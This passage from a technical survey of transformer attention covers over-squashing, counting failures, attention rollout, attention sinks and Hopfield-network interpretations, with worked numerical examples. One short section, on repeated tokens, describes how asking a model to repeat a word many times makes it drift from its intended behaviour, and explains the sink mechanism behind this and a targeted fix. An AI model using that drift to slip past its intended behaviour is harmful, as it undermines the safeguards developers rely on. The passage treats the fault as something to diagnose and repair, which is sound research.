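The bound is only an upper limit. If all paths from a token have tiny weights, that token can't matter much, but a token with many heavy paths may still have no influence, since the value matrices can discard its content. So the bound doesn't show that early tokens dominate in a trained model. Barbero and colleagues do prove that, under restrictive assumptions, only the first token matters as the number of layers goes to infinity, but they call this a limiting case that many mechanisms prevent. One such mechanism is sharp attention, which leaves most paths with almost no weight. (Attention sinks, heads that put most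 of their weight on the first token, may have a similar effect.)

### Representational collapse in copying and counting

The best-known theorem in the same paper concerns a prompt and a copy of it that repeats the last token once more. Barbero and colleagues prove that the final vectors of the two last tokens become arbitrarily close as the prompts get longer, which they call representational collapse. Computers store these vectors with limited precision, often in 16-bit formats, so beyond some length the two become the same numbers, and the model has to give the same answer to both prompts. If the question is how many times the last token occurs, at least one answer is wrong.

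The softmax causes this. In the earlier example with two tokens, the matching key received 73.1% of the attention. With one matching key and 299 that score zero, it receives 0.9%. Multiplying the query vector by ten would raise that share to 98.7%, so a head can still focus on one token at any given sequence length. But if the scores have an upper limit, each token's share eventually shrinks towards zero as the sequence grows, and so does the effect of adding one more copy.

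The proof also assumes that both sequences end in the same token, because the residual connection would otherwise carry the difference through to the output, and that the effect of position decays to zero with distance. Barbero and colleagues acknowledge that the rotary position embeddings used in many current models don't always satisfy the second assumption. They simulated a single untrained layer with several position schemes, and the vectors converged in each case.

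Barbero and colleagues ran their experiments in 2024, mainly on Gemini 1.5, then one of Google's leading models. They asked it for the last digit of a string of ones that ended in a zero. When the string reached about 300 digits, the model began to answer "one". Reporting a zero at the start of the string was much easier. The model also did better when the prompt warned that the digit was not necessarily a one, and when ones and zeros alternated.

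The counting tasks included adding up a row of ones, counting the ones in a string, and counting how often a word appears in a sentence. Errors grew quickly with length, even when the model was prompted to work step by step. For long inputs, 100 was by far the most common answer, which suggests that the model was estimating instead of counting. Attention is also poorly suited to counting because it takes an average. Without a mask or position information, its output depends only on proportions, so the strings 10 and 1100 produce identical vectors for their ones and zeros.

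These failures don't prove that collapse caused them, and the copying test doesn't compare the pair of sequences in the theorem. Barbero and colleagues found more direct evidence inside Gemma 7B by measuring the distance between the final vectors for a string of ones and the same string with an extra one. By about 50 digits, the distance was close to the smallest difference the number format can represent. The vectors converged later when the digits were random. The prediction that they would converge could have failed, since training might have produced attention heads sharp enough to keep the vectors apart at such short lengths.

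The theory also led to possible fixes. Putting a comma after every third digit kept Gemma's vectors well separated, although the published comparison measures distances, not whether the answers were correct. Barbero and colleagues also recommend sliding-window attention, already used in Gemma 2, which limits a layer's attention to recent tokens and so divides the weight among fewer tokens. They expect the collapse to happen sooner at lower numerical precision, which is commonly used to make models cheaper to run.

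The specific failure lengths are a poor guide to later models. The theorem guarantees a failure at some length if its assumptions hold, but that length depends on how sharp the trained heads are and on numerical precision. A model can also use a short program to count, though Barbero and colleagues point out that it still has to copy the input into the program correctly.

### Whether these results needed graphs

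Most of this mathematics doesn't depend on graphs. Dong and colleagues proved rank collapse for transformers directly. Researchers first studied vanishing gradients in recurrent networks in the 1990s. The proof of representational collapse is an inequality about the softmax. Even the over-squashing bound comes from applying the chain rule layer by layer. Barbero and colleagues note that others had made a similar observation about counting paths in deep recurrent networks.

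Ideas about how to build deep networks seem to have passed mostly from transformers to graph networks. Transformers had residual connections and normalisation from the start. Arroyo and colleagues suspect that the habit of stacking graph layers without them was one cause of the over-smoothing that graph researchers repeatedly reported. Graph networks that adopted transformer-style blocks have since achieved some of the best results in their field.

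The graph view can more plausibly be credited with prompting the question behind over-squashing. Graph researchers were used to asking how strongly one node can affect another and which connections form a bottleneck. One of Barbero's co-authors, Petar Veličković, had helped to invent the graph attention network, which uses attention to weight each node's neighbours. This background plausibly led the team to ask how a token's position in the causal graph limits its influence. Someone could have derived the same bound from path expansion, but researchers using that method had been looking for mechanisms in the weights, not for limits on what reaches the last token.

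### Attention rollout and attention flow

Treating attention as a graph also produced tools for tracing attention back to the input. In the upper layers of a transformer, the vector at each position already mixes information from many tokens, so attention to that position is not the same as attention to the token that started there. Abnar and Zuidema proposed two such tools in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020).

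Attention rollout averages the heads in each layer, mixes the result half and half with the identity matrix to represent the residual connection, and multiplies the layers together:

R = A⁽ᴸ⁾ ⋯ A⁽¹⁾, with A⁽ˡ⁾ = ½(α⁽ˡ⁾ + I)

Each entry of R is the sum of the weights of all paths between two tokens. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) shows this for a small case. The 33% to 22% shares above are the last row of such a matrix. Attention flow treats the weights as pipe capacities and finds the largest possible flow from a position back to each input token. It is much slower, with a running time that grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens instead of the square.

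Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer model to predict whether a verb should be singular or plural, and blanked out one word at a time to see how much each mattered. At the top layer, raw attention had a rank correlation of 0.29 with these effects, against 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. However, raw attention in the first layer reached 0.69, so a much simpler method did almost as well. On DistilBERT, a larger pretrained model, they compared the scores with the gradient of the output, and no method had a correlation above 0.14. They also warned that a causal mask biases rollout and flow towards early tokens, which the 33% share illustrates, and that applying them to a GPT-style model would require a correction. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) adds that Abnar and Zuidema compared their methods only with raw attention.

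Later comparisons, mostly on images, are mixed. *What Helps---and What Hurts* (2026) deletes image patches in order of their scores, first starting from the most important and then from the least important. If the ranking is faithful, the prediction should fail early in the first case and late in the second. Rollout did worst of four methods on ImageNet, with a difference of 0.27 between the two cases, against 0.34 to 0.38 for the others. It ranked in the middle of eight methods in *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), which tests models that reason about images and text. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) reports a better result on a small vision transformer, where the deletion score was 0.211 for rollout and 0.367 for last-layer attention alone (lower is better). On a second dataset, rollout did worse than RISE, a method that needs no access to the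 model's internals.

Rollout leaves out the value vectors and the feed-forward layers, so it can give a large weight to a token that receives a lot of attention but passes on almost nothing. *Explaining RhythmFormer* (2026) examines a model that estimates a person's pulse from video and lets each position attend to only a few others. About 48% of the weight that rollout assigned between different positions belonged to pairs that the model did not allow to attend to each other. Some of this weight may reflect real influence, since information can travel through an intermediate position. But scaling each token by the size of its value vector put more of the weight on skin, where the pulse is visible, in all 141 clips.

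Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, found that rollout has a more basic problem. In a deep transformer, it can give practically the same list of sources for every token. They trained transformers with 3 to 20 layers to predict people's age from 72 blood measurements, with one token per measurement. They then computed the Dobrushin coefficient of the rollout matrix, which is 0 if all tokens have identical rows and 1 if some pair of rows has no overlap. The coefficient fell from 0.17 at 3 layers to 0.0000015 at 20, while the accuracy of the predictions hardly changed with depth.

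Rollout's formula accounts for the speed of this decline. If all tokens in each layer attended the same way, the coefficient after L layers would be exactly ½ᴸ, because half of each matrix is the identity. The measured values are within a factor of two of this at every depth. Abnar and Zuidema chose the ½ as a convention and did not measure it in a model. So the matrix over-smooths as the theory predicts, but this results from multiplying such matrices together and doesn't show that the token vectors became alike.

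Biccari and colleagues also compared rollout with an approximation to SHAP, a standard method for scoring how much each input contributed to a prediction. On average, half to three quarters of the six measurements ranked highest by one method were also in the other's top six, but the correlation between the full rankings was close to zero. They conclude that rollout describes how attention spreads and is not a faithful explanation of the model's output.

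El, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Mechanistic Interpretability of Graph Transformers via Attention Graphs*, built a similar tool explicitly on the equivalence. They trained small transformers to classify the nodes of real graphs, such as citation networks of scientific papers. They then averaged attention over heads, multiplied it over layers and kept only the strong connections. When the models could attend to any node, the F1 score for the overlap between these connections and the real links stayed below 4%, where 100% is a perfect match. A trained transformer can therefore use a graph very different from the one in its data.

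In these models, a few "reference nodes" received strong attention from all the others, and El and colleagues suggest that the models classify a node by comparing it with them. They did not test this by removing the reference nodes. The pattern was clearest with two layers, and part of it may come from the method. Multiplying attention matrices tends to make the rows of the product alike, which looks the same as every node attending to the same few. The models had at most two layers and two heads.

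The graph mapping alone would only relabel the transformer, but the work around it passes the prediction test with the convergence result in Gemma 7B and nearly passes the intervention test with the comma result. Rollout is a working tool, but it has performed poorly against rival methods. None of these results has yet changed what a safety team would check.

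## Attention sinks as a test of the graph view

In most large language models, many attention heads put most of their weight on the first token, even though it is often just a marker for the start of a sequence. Xiao and colleagues named this pattern the attention sink. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) use the over-squashing bound to argue that sinks keep deep models from mixing their tokens too much. If so, the graph view explains a common feature of trained models and predicts where it should be strongest.

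### A head that does almost nothing

Softmax weights add up to one, so a head cannot give every token zero weight. It can still output almost nothing by attending mostly to a token with a tiny value vector. In the earlier example with two keys, the scores were 1 and 0, the values were 2 and 4, and the output was 2.54. Adding a first token with score 5 and value 0 gives that token 97.6% of the weight and reduces the output to 0.06, so the head leaves the residual stream almost unchanged.

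First tokens in trained models work much like this. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) found in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* that, from an early layer on, the first token's vector in Llama 3 8B is far longer than those of other tokens, while its keys and values are much shorter. Heads still attend to it because its key points in nearly the same direction as their queries. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Gemma 7B that attends to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the start token. The apostrophe has a large value vector and the start token a very small one, so the head works like an if-else statement.

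Gu and colleagues measure sinks by counting heads:

sink rate = (1/LH) Σ (over layers and heads) 1[ (1/T) Σₜ αₜ₁ > ε ]

Here L is the number of layers, H the number of heads per layer and T the number of tokens. The bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The sink rate is the share of heads whose average weight on the first token exceeds ε, usually set to 0.3. The rate tends to fall on longer texts, so Gu and colleagues compare models at a fixed length, such as 64 tokens.

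### The over-mixing argument

Barbero and colleagues extend the over-squashing bound to layers with several heads. The bound is still a sum over paths between two tokens, but the weight of each step now sums the attention from all heads. More layers, heads or tokens mean more or heavier paths, so a small change to one token could alter the others more. Barbero and colleagues call this effect "over-mixing" when it is harmful, and connect it to rank collapse.

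A sink takes weight away from the paths between other tokens. Under a causal mask, the first token receives nothing from later tokens, so attending to it cannot spread information about them. In the earlier example with five tokens, three layers and half the weight on the residual connection, the second token supplied 20% of what reached the last position. If every later token instead puts 80% of its attention on the first token and spreads the rest evenly, the second token's share falls to 2.7%.

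Barbero and colleagues therefore expected stronger sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer contexts. This doesn't strictly follow from the bound, because the actual influence can stay the same when its upper limit rises. The prediction could also have failed if training didn't produce sinks to counter the risk of over-mixing.

### Evidence from language models

Barbero and colleagues found higher sink rates in larger Llama 3.1 models. On 170 texts, with a strict threshold of 0.8, the rate was 45.97% for the 8B model, 73.49% for the 70B model and 78.29% for the 405B model. These models have 32, 80 and 126 layers, but they also differ in width and number of heads, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of depth. Larger models might have more specialised heads that would be inactive on most texts. Gu and colleagues compared sizes within five model families and found clearer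 sinks in larger models only in Pythia. The threshold may explain part of the disagreement, since Llama 3 8B already has a sink rate of 99% at a threshold of 0.3, and larger models could hardly score higher.

**Context length.** Barbero and colleagues also trained models of about 120 million parameters on 5 billion tokens each, varying the context length. The models trained on 128 tokens at a time formed almost no sinks, while those trained on longer contexts formed many. All reached similar losses. This is the best-controlled of the tests because model size and the amount of data stayed the same. But it can't show whether sinks form because of over-mixing across the whole network or because of a simpler problem within each head. A longer text contains more irrelevant tokens, whose small weights add up, so a head needs a stronger sink to keep its output near zero.

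Changing "greatest" to "best" in a passage about Shakespeare affected the other tokens' vectors in Gemma 7B, and the effect spread much further without the start token. This perturbation test comes closest to measuring mixing, but it covers only one word in one passage. Removing the start token may also disrupt the model in other ways.

**Removing the start token.** A small model trained with the same start token in every sequence had a sink rate of 90.84%. Without that token, the rate fell to 0.05% and the loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56. A model trained without a fixed start token formed sinks on whatever token came first, with a rate of 65% and a loss of 2.70, so the position matters more than the token. The jump in loss shows that the first model depended on its start token, but doesn't explain why. Both over-mixing and heads that write to the stream when they should be inactive would raise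 the loss.

### Other ways to switch a head off

If a sink is an off switch, models with a different off switch should not need a sink on the first token. Gu and colleagues tested this in models of about 60 million parameters by giving each head an extra learned key whose value they fixed at zero. About 73% of heads used the extra key as a sink, none used the first token, and the loss barely changed. When the extra key had a large fixed value instead, sinks moved back to the first token.

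They also replaced the softmax with a sigmoid, which gives each token a weight between 0 and 1 without making the weights add up to one. The sink rate fell from 18.18% to 0.44%, but rose to 30.24% when they rescaled the sigmoid weights to add up to one. In models with a billion parameters, the sigmoid reduced the rate from 45.11% to 2.46%, but the loss was slightly higher (3.10 instead of 3.07). In the small models, plain linear attention formed no sinks, but its loss was clearly higher. A version of linear attention with positive weights that add up to one had a sink rate of 53.65%.

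In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) kept the softmax and added a gate, which multiplies each head's output by numbers between 0 and 1 computed from the current token. In a model with 15 billion parameters, the gate reduced the first token's average share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8%, and the model predicted text better. When they restricted the gates to values between 0.5 and 1, the share was 45.1%, so the gates replace sinks only if they can fall close to 0.

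These experiments strongly support the off-switch reading, but they don't refute the over-mixing account, since a closed gate also limits mixing. Arroyo and colleagues describe gating as a more direct way to prevent over-mixing. The account is therefore compatible with models both with and without sinks, so testing it properly would require measuring how much mixing occurs in each.

Not every replacement for softmax works as well in large models. *Underscoring the Problem* (2026) discusses Softpick, an attention function that needs no sink and performs almost as well as softmax in small models but falls further behind as models grow.

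### Massive activations and compression

The first token's vector is so long because a few of its entries, called massive activations, are enormous. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo et al., 2025) reports that removing what the first feed-forward layer adds to the first token in Llama 3 8B prevented massive activations from forming. The share of heads with sinks, which normally reaches 85% to 100%, dropped to zero.

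Massive activations also explain why the matrix of token vectors is close to rank one in the middle layers, an effect known as compression. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove that one very long vector is enough to cause this. For example, if the first token's vector has a squared length of 10,000 and 100 other tokens have a squared length of 1 each, a single direction accounts for at least 99% of the total squared length. So compression in this sense doesn't show that the other tokens have become alike.

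Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues keep the over-mixing idea but propose that mixing varies with depth. Early layers mix tokens broadly, middle layers use sinks to stop the mixing, and the last layers attend sharply to particular tokens. However, massive activations are not necessary for sinks. When Qiu and colleagues gated the value vectors instead of the heads' outputs, the average size of the largest activations fell from 1,053 to 125, but the first token still received 29.7% of the attention. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes another change to training that suppressed massive activations while sinks persisted.

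### A graph transformer that rarely forms sinks

If transformers are graph networks and sinks protect them from over-mixing, we might expect transformers that process real graphs to form sinks too. In *Why don't Graph Transformers attend to the same token?*, Bismuth (2026) tested this with GRIT, a leading graph transformer in which nodes exchange information only through attention. The main task was to predict a property of molecules with about 23 atoms. Because a molecule has no first atom, Bismuth measured the largest share of heads in a layer that sink on the same atom.

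GRIT's sink rate was 0.09, while small language models had rates of 0.95 to 1.00 on texts of the same length. GRIT doesn't score pairs of nodes with a dot product. When Bismuth replaced GRIT's scoring function with a dot product and changed nothing else, the rate rose to 0.68.

The change also made GRIT much less accurate, so the sinks might have been a symptom of poor training. Bismuth therefore compared models with matching accuracy:

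| Model | Test error | Sink rate |
|---|---|---|
| GRIT | 0.064 | 0.09 |
| GRIT with dot product | 0.373 | 0.68 |
| GRIT without graph information | 0.542 | 0.21 |
| Dot-product version without graph information | 0.543 | 0.53 |
| GraphGPS with an added blank node | 0.066 | 0.56 |

Low accuracy does not explain the sinks. Without information about the bonds, both scoring functions gave equally poor predictions, but the dot product produced sinks more than twice as often. GraphGPS, another graph transformer, uses dot products and matches GRIT's accuracy, but its sink rate is six times as high.

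A dot product grows with the length of the key, so a node with a long vector can attract attention from every other node. GRIT's score levels off as the key gets longer. Doubling the length of one atom's vector made that atom a sink in up to 38.8% of heads with the dot product, but in at most 0.2% of GRIT's heads. Adding a blank node connected to every atom, the counterpart of a start token, left GRIT's sink rate at 0.095.

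Bismuth also asked whether the graph itself could prevent sinks, and proved three upper limits on s, the average attention that a node receives from all n nodes:

- **Symmetry:** s ≤ 1/m, where m is the number of nodes that the model cannot tell apart from this one, including itself. In a ring of eight identical atoms, no atom can receive more than 1/8.
- **Locality:** s ≤ λ + (1 − λ)b/n, where b is the number of nodes within some chosen distance and λ is the largest share of attention that any node sends beyond that distance.
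- **Score range:** s ≤ e^Δ / (e^Δ + n − 1), where Δ is the largest gap between the scores that any one node assigns.

The first two limits depend on the graph, and on real molecules they ruled out a sink in at most 5.1% of heads, because few atoms have an exact counterpart and attention reaches far beyond an atom's neighbours. The third limit doesn't explain GRIT's behaviour either, because a sink among 23 atoms requires a gap of 2.24, and GRIT's scoring function allows gaps of 2.7 to 11.7, depending on the layer.

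### Softmax dispersion in long contexts

The limit on the range of attention scores quantifies softmax dispersion, the thinning of attention over long inputs that causes representational collapse. If the gap between the highest and lowest scores is 5, one token can receive at most 87% of the attention among 23 tokens, 13% among 1,000 and 0.15% among 100,000. Veličković and colleagues proved that attention over all tokens cannot stay sharp on texts sufficiently longer than those in training, because a finite vocabulary limits this gap.

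The same limit applies to sinks. To receive 80% of the attention, a token needs a gap of at least 5.5 among 64 tokens and 12.9 among 100,000. This may be one reason gated models cope better with longer texts. At their training length of 32,000 tokens, Qiu and colleagues' models with and without gates scored about the same on RULER, a long-context benchmark. Changing the position encoding then extended both models to 128,000 tokens without retraining. At that length, the gated model scored 58.8 and the ungated model 31.7. Qiu and colleagues suspect that the ungated model's sinks adapted poorly to the new encoding, but offer no rigorous explanation.

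Dispersion also complicates one of Bismuth's results. Bismuth trained GRIT separately on four sets of larger molecules, with average sizes from 56 to 245 atoms. The sink rate fell from 0.238 on the smallest to 0.045 on the largest, whereas language models form more sinks when trained on longer contexts. This fall may not be evidence against over-mixing, because a node in a larger graph has more competitors and is less likely to reach the fixed threshold of 0.3. Attention to the most-attended atom rose from 7.4 to 16.1 times an equal share. Bismuth made this comparison only with GRIT, so a graph transformer with dot products might still behave like language models.

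### What remains of the over-mixing account

A bigger problem for the over-mixing explanation is that Bismuth's graph transformers showed little over-smoothing at 10 layers. The dot-product models formed sinks anyway, and GRIT stayed free of over-smoothing without them. Over-mixing may still explain why sinks are so strong in deep language models, but sinks seem able to form without it. They may need only a dot product, a softmax and a distinguishable node to attend to.

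The study is limited to one alternative scoring function, to molecules, and to networks much shallower than Llama 3.1 405B. It also measures how much attention a node receives rather than how much mixing occurs. If every node attends only to the same node, they all receive the same vector, which is complete mixing. In a language model, the causal mask and the sink's small value vector make a sink harmless in this respect. Molecules have no causal mask, so a sink atom could in principle collect information from all the others and send it back.

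Bismuth's ablations suggest that this rarely happens. In the dot-product models, removing all attention to the most-attended atom produced 1.00 to 1.22 times the error of removing attention to a random atom. The ratio for GRIT was 2.06, though with a wide margin of error (±0.79). GRIT's predictions seem to depend on its most-attended atoms, while the sinks in the other models have little effect.

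### Moving attention away from the sink

Some tasks need more mixing between tokens. In *SLASH the Sink*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave language models graphs written as lists of edges. Some heads connected edges that start from the same node, but put most of their attention on the sink. If every token gives the sink a weight of λ, the differences between the tokens' attention outputs shrink to 1 − λ times their size without the sink.

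This is compatible with the claim that sinks keep tokens distinct. The attention outputs become alike, but they are also small, so the residual stream preserves the existing differences between tokens. However, each token receives little information from its neighbours in the graph.

Liu and colleagues moved part of the sink's attention to other tokens in selected layers, without retraining. This raised Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on nine graph tasks from 0.174 to 0.367. Some of the improvement may be unrelated to graphs. On one set of molecular classification questions, the unmodified model scored 0.003, far below chance, which suggests that it often failed to give a usable answer. Models already fine-tuned for graph tasks gained little, and on a sentiment task the change reduced Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 0.638 to 0.583.

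### Repeated tokens

Sinks also help explain a security problem. Language models asked to repeat a word many times can drift into unrelated text, so even ordinary users can make them depart from their intended behaviour. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) traced this drift to the sink mechanism in Llama 2 and found similar patterns in other Llama models and in Mistral.

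The first attention layer marks the first token, and a few neurons in an early feed-forward layer respond to the mark by adding very large values to that token's vector. The mark probably depends on the first token being able to attend only to itself. Its attention output is therefore a single value vector, while other tokens usually receive a mixture. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) identifies this difference as one cause of sinks at the first position.

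A long run of identical tokens stops the mechanism from working, because the average of identical values is that value. If both values in the example with two keys were 2, the output would be 2 whatever the weights. Text before the run affects the output at first, but softmax dispersion shrinks its share of attention as the run grows. Yona and colleagues prove that the last repeated token's vector converges to the vector the same token would have on its own. The model then treats the repeated tokens as first tokens, and they attract the attention that normally goes to the sink.

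Disabling the responsible neurons greatly reduced the abnormally long vectors. Yona and colleagues also fixed the repetition problem with a targeted correction that did not harm performance on other tasks.

The work on sinks passes the prediction test because of the context-length result. It also passes the intervention test, though less convincingly, because of Liu and colleagues' change to attention. The repeated-token finding passes the safety test because it gives developers a specific fault to check for and repair, although researchers needed ordinary inspection of trained models as well as theory to identify the neurons.

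## Attention as retrieval from a Hopfield network

The graph view treats attention as mixing tokens, but a head can also be seen as looking something up. An associative memory stores a set of patterns and, given a damaged or partial copy of one, restores the original. *Hopfield Networks is All You Need* (Ramsauer et al., 2020) showed that the softmax attention formula is identical to one update of such a memory, with the keys as the stored patterns and the query as the damaged copy. There are theorems about how many patterns the memory can hold and how quickly it finds them, but few of them apply to a transformer, because it makes only one update before moving on to new keys.

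### The 1982 network

John Hopfield's network of 1982 has d units, each set to +1 or −1. It stores patterns x₁ to x_N as a sum of outer products, W = Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ. This is the outer-product memory again, with every pattern serving as both key and value. Recall starts from a damaged pattern ξ. The network updates its units one at a time, setting each to the sign of the matching entry in Wξ. If units have no connection to themselves, these changes never raise the energy

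E(ξ) = −½ ξᵀWξ

The state therefore moves downhill until it reaches a local minimum, ideally the stored pattern closest to where it started.

Storing too many patterns makes recall unreliable. In the product Wx₁, the pattern x₁ contributes d times itself, and each other pattern adds a random error of about √d to every unit. With N patterns, the total error per unit is about √(Nd), compared with a signal of d. Ramsauer and colleagues review two known limits. The network can store about 0.138d random patterns if small errors in the recalled patterns are acceptable, and at that point the typical error in Wx₁ is 37% of the signal. Recalling every pattern perfectly requires fewer than d/(4 log d) patterns. For 1,000 units, the two limits are 138 and 36.

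### Steeper energies

In 2016, Dmitry Krotov and Hopfield wrote the energy as a sum over patterns, −Σ F(xᵢ·ξ). With F(z) = z², this is the 1982 network. They replaced the square with a higher power, zⁿ, which raises the capacity from a multiple of d to a multiple of dⁿ⁻¹, and called the result a dense associative memory. A year later, Demircigil and colleagues used an exponential for F and raised the capacity to 2^(d/2) patterns.

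A steeper function improves retrieval because it gives the best match more weight relative to the others. With 64 units, the correct pattern has a dot product of 64 with itself, while a random pattern's dot product with it is typically about 8. Squaring these gives 4,096 and 64, so 64 wrong patterns together weigh as much as the right one. With the exponential, the right pattern outweighs a typical wrong one by a factor of about 10²⁴.

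At the headline capacity of 2^(d/2) patterns, each pattern is still a resting point, but the network can no longer repair damage to any of them. Under Demircigil and colleagues' formula, the capacity grows as e^(0.184d) if up to 10% of the d units may start out wrong. For 64 units, that is about 130,000 patterns, compared with 4.3 billion if nothing needs repair, although the theorem strictly covers only very large networks.

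### The continuous network

Keys and queries are lists of real numbers, so Ramsauer and colleagues needed a version without binary units. They took the logarithm of Demircigil's energy and added a term that stops the state from growing without limit:

E(ξ) = −(1/β) log Σ exp(β xᵢ·ξ) + ½ ξ·ξ + (1/β) log N + ½M²

Here M is the length of the longest pattern, and the last two terms are constants that keep the energy from going below zero. The number β controls how strongly the best match dominates. The gradient of this energy is ξ − X softmax(βXᵀξ), where the columns of X are the patterns. One step of gradient descent with step size 1 subtracts the gradient from ξ, which leaves

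ξ ← X softmax(βXᵀξ)

If the patterns are keys, ξ is a query and β = 1/√d, the softmax gives the usual attention weights. Multiplying the retrieved key by one more matrix turns it into a value.

Ramsauer and colleagues proved three main results about this network:

- **Convergence:** under repeated updates, the energy settles and the state approaches points where the gradient is zero. These may be minima or saddle points, and they need not lie near any stored pattern.
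- **Capacity:** for random patterns of equal length, the network can store at least √p · c^((d−1)/4) of them, where p is the accepted probability of failure and c depends mainly on β and the patterns' length.
- **Speed:** if a pattern's dot product with itself exceeds its dot product with every other pattern by a wide margin Δ, one update from a nearby state almost reaches the fixed point. The remaining error shrinks exponentially with βΔ.

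The guaranteed capacity grows exponentially with d, but it can still be tiny. For patterns with 64 entries, β = 1 and p = 0.001, the guaranteed capacity is about 5 patterns if their length is about 8, and about 1.7 million if they are three times as long. Standard attention uses β = 1/8 for keys with 64 entries, so the keys would have to be almost three times as long as these patterns for the same guarantee. How much a head could store therefore depends on how long its keys and queries are after training.

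### The two-key example as a memory

In the earlier example, the keys were (1,0) and (0,1) and the query was (1,0). At β = 1, the first update gives weights of 0.731 and 0.269. Using the result as the next query lowers the first weight to 0.614, and further updates lower it to 0.557 and eventually to 0.5. The output is then the average of both keys, regardless of which key the query started at. At β = 4, the first weight is 0.982 after one update and settles near 0.979, so the network retrieves the first key almost exactly.

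The energy changes from one basin to two at β = 2. *Stochastic Attention via Langevin Dynamics on the Modern Hopfield Energy* (Alswaidan and Varner, 2026) proves that there is a single basin whenever βσ² < 2, where σ is the largest factor by which X can stretch a vector, which is 1 here. The average of the two keys has an energy of 0.25 at every β. At β = 1, the average is the bottom of the only basin, and the query starts above it at 0.38. At β = 4, the average lies on a ridge between two basins, and the query starts below it at 0.169. With the β of 1/8 that a transformer uses for 64-entry keys, two keys at right angles would need to be longer than 4 to have separate basins.

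Adding a third key produces an intermediate case. Suppose the keys are (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0.8,0,0.6), with the last close to the first. At β = 4, starting from the first key, the weights settle at about 49%, 1.5% and 49%. The memory separates the two similar keys from the other one but not from each other. Ramsauer and colleagues call this a metastable state. Their theory has three kinds of fixed point: an average over all patterns, an average over a group of similar ones, and a point near a single pattern.

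### Where transformers depart from the theory

A transformer makes only one update, so the result may not be near a fixed point. At β = 1, attention gives weights of 0.731 and 0.269, which match neither a stored key nor the average that further updates would reach. The convergence theorem doesn't apply to a single step, and the speed theorem is useful only when the keys are well separated.

The residual connection changes the dynamics too. The following table shows the weight on the first key at β = 1 if the same two keys stay in place for three updates:

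| Update rule | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output replaces the query | 0.731 | 0.614 | 0.557 |
| Output added to the query | 0.731 | 0.812 | 0.890 |
| Output added, then rescaled to length one | 0.731 | 0.697 | 0.669 |

Under the Hopfield rule, the state drifts towards the average of the stored patterns. Adding a residual connection without rescaling moves the same memory towards retrieval instead. Rescaling the vector, a crude stand-in for layer normalisation, restores the drift towards the average but slows it. We can therefore infer little about how a stack of residual layers would behave from the fixed point that the original theory predicts.

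*Revisiting Transformer Layer Parameterization Through Causal Energy Minimization* (Xu, Couturier and colleagues, 2026) accounts for the residual connection by dropping the term ½ ξ·ξ from the energy. Gradient descent on the remaining energy adds the attention output to the old vector, as a transformer does. But this energy has no minimum, since it can keep falling as the vector grows, so the theorems about fixed points no longer apply.

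Their derivation also requires tied weights. The value matrix must equal the key matrix, and the output matrix must equal the query matrix (transposed, in the notation used here). The path expansion's OV circuit W_OW_V must then equal its QK circuit W_QᵀW_K, so the same matrix would determine both where a head attends and what it writes to the stream.

The induction head does not work like this. In the "Aunt Sally" example, the key at "Sally" contains "Aunt", while the value contains "Sally". If the text also mentioned an Aunt Polly, an ideal induction head would have two nearly identical keys with different values, and no matrix could turn the retrieved key into the right name. So the induction head, one of the best-understood mechanisms in language models, performs retrieval without descending the Hopfield energy.

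Every layer computes new keys from new vectors, so each layer has its own energy function. A step that lowers one layer's energy may raise the next layer's. Training also sets the key and query projections, so the keys are not the random patterns that the capacity theorem assumes.

The part of the Hopfield account that holds up is mostly a fact about the softmax. If one of N keys has a score, before multiplication by β, at least Δ higher than every other key's, its weight is at least 1/(1 + (N−1)e^(−βΔ)). This bound holds for any head with any values, and it can be proved without an energy function. Bismuth's limit on sinks uses the same expression as an upper bound.

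Alswaidan and Varner write that every attention head implicitly minimises the Hopfield energy, but their equation sets the keys equal to the values. Their tests on handwritten digits use the images as patterns and involve no trained head. One could test the claim in a language model by comparing each head's OV circuit with its QK circuit, and by recording whether the energy falls when the head's output is added to the residual stream.

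### Sorting BERT's heads

Ramsauer and colleagues used the three kinds of fixed point to analyse BERT, a language model from Google that fills in missing words and has no causal mask. For each token in each head, they counted how many attention weights, starting with the largest, it takes to reach a total of 90%. They then sorted the heads by the median count. For a text of 512 tokens, the classes are as follows:

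| Class | Tokens needed for 90% | Layers where common |
|---|---|---|
| I | more than 256 | first |
| II | 65 to 256 | 3 to 5 |
| III | 17 to 64 | 10 to 12 |
| IV | 16 or fewer | 6 to 8 |

Ramsauer and colleagues next forced all heads in one layer at a time to average uniformly, by setting β to 0, and measured the effect on about 500 sequences. Predictions hardly changed when they did this to the first layer, but became much worse when they did it to one of the last layers. This suggested that something simpler could replace attention in the first layer, so they trained a small BERT in which each first-layer head gives every position a fixed bell-shaped window over the text, with a learned centre and width. The attention weights then no longer depend on the words. In a standard BERT head, this would replace 98,304 query and key weights with 1,024 numbers. They report no substantial loss of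 performance.

They also followed a small BERT with 12 layers of 4 heads through training. At first, the heads averaged over almost everything. After about 9,000 updates, the loss dropped sharply and most heads moved to class II or IV, where they stayed. Heads in the last layers kept changing and moved towards class III. According to the theory, class IV heads stop learning because nearly all their weight is on one token. Small changes to the scores then barely affect the softmax, so almost no training signal reaches the query and key matrices. As with induction heads, the timing alone doesn't show that the switch caused the drop in loss.

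This analysis probably didn't need Hopfield networks. The count measures how concentrated attention is after one update, and anyone could compute it without knowing about fixed points. Ramsauer and colleagues acknowledge that other studies had already reported averaging in the lower layers.

Attention sinks complicate the classes further, because class IV includes both heads that retrieve a single useful token and heads that a sink has switched off. Forcing a switched-off head to average would make it write to the stream. Some of the damage in the later layers might therefore come from this unwanted writing, and not from the loss of information that the heads had been collecting.

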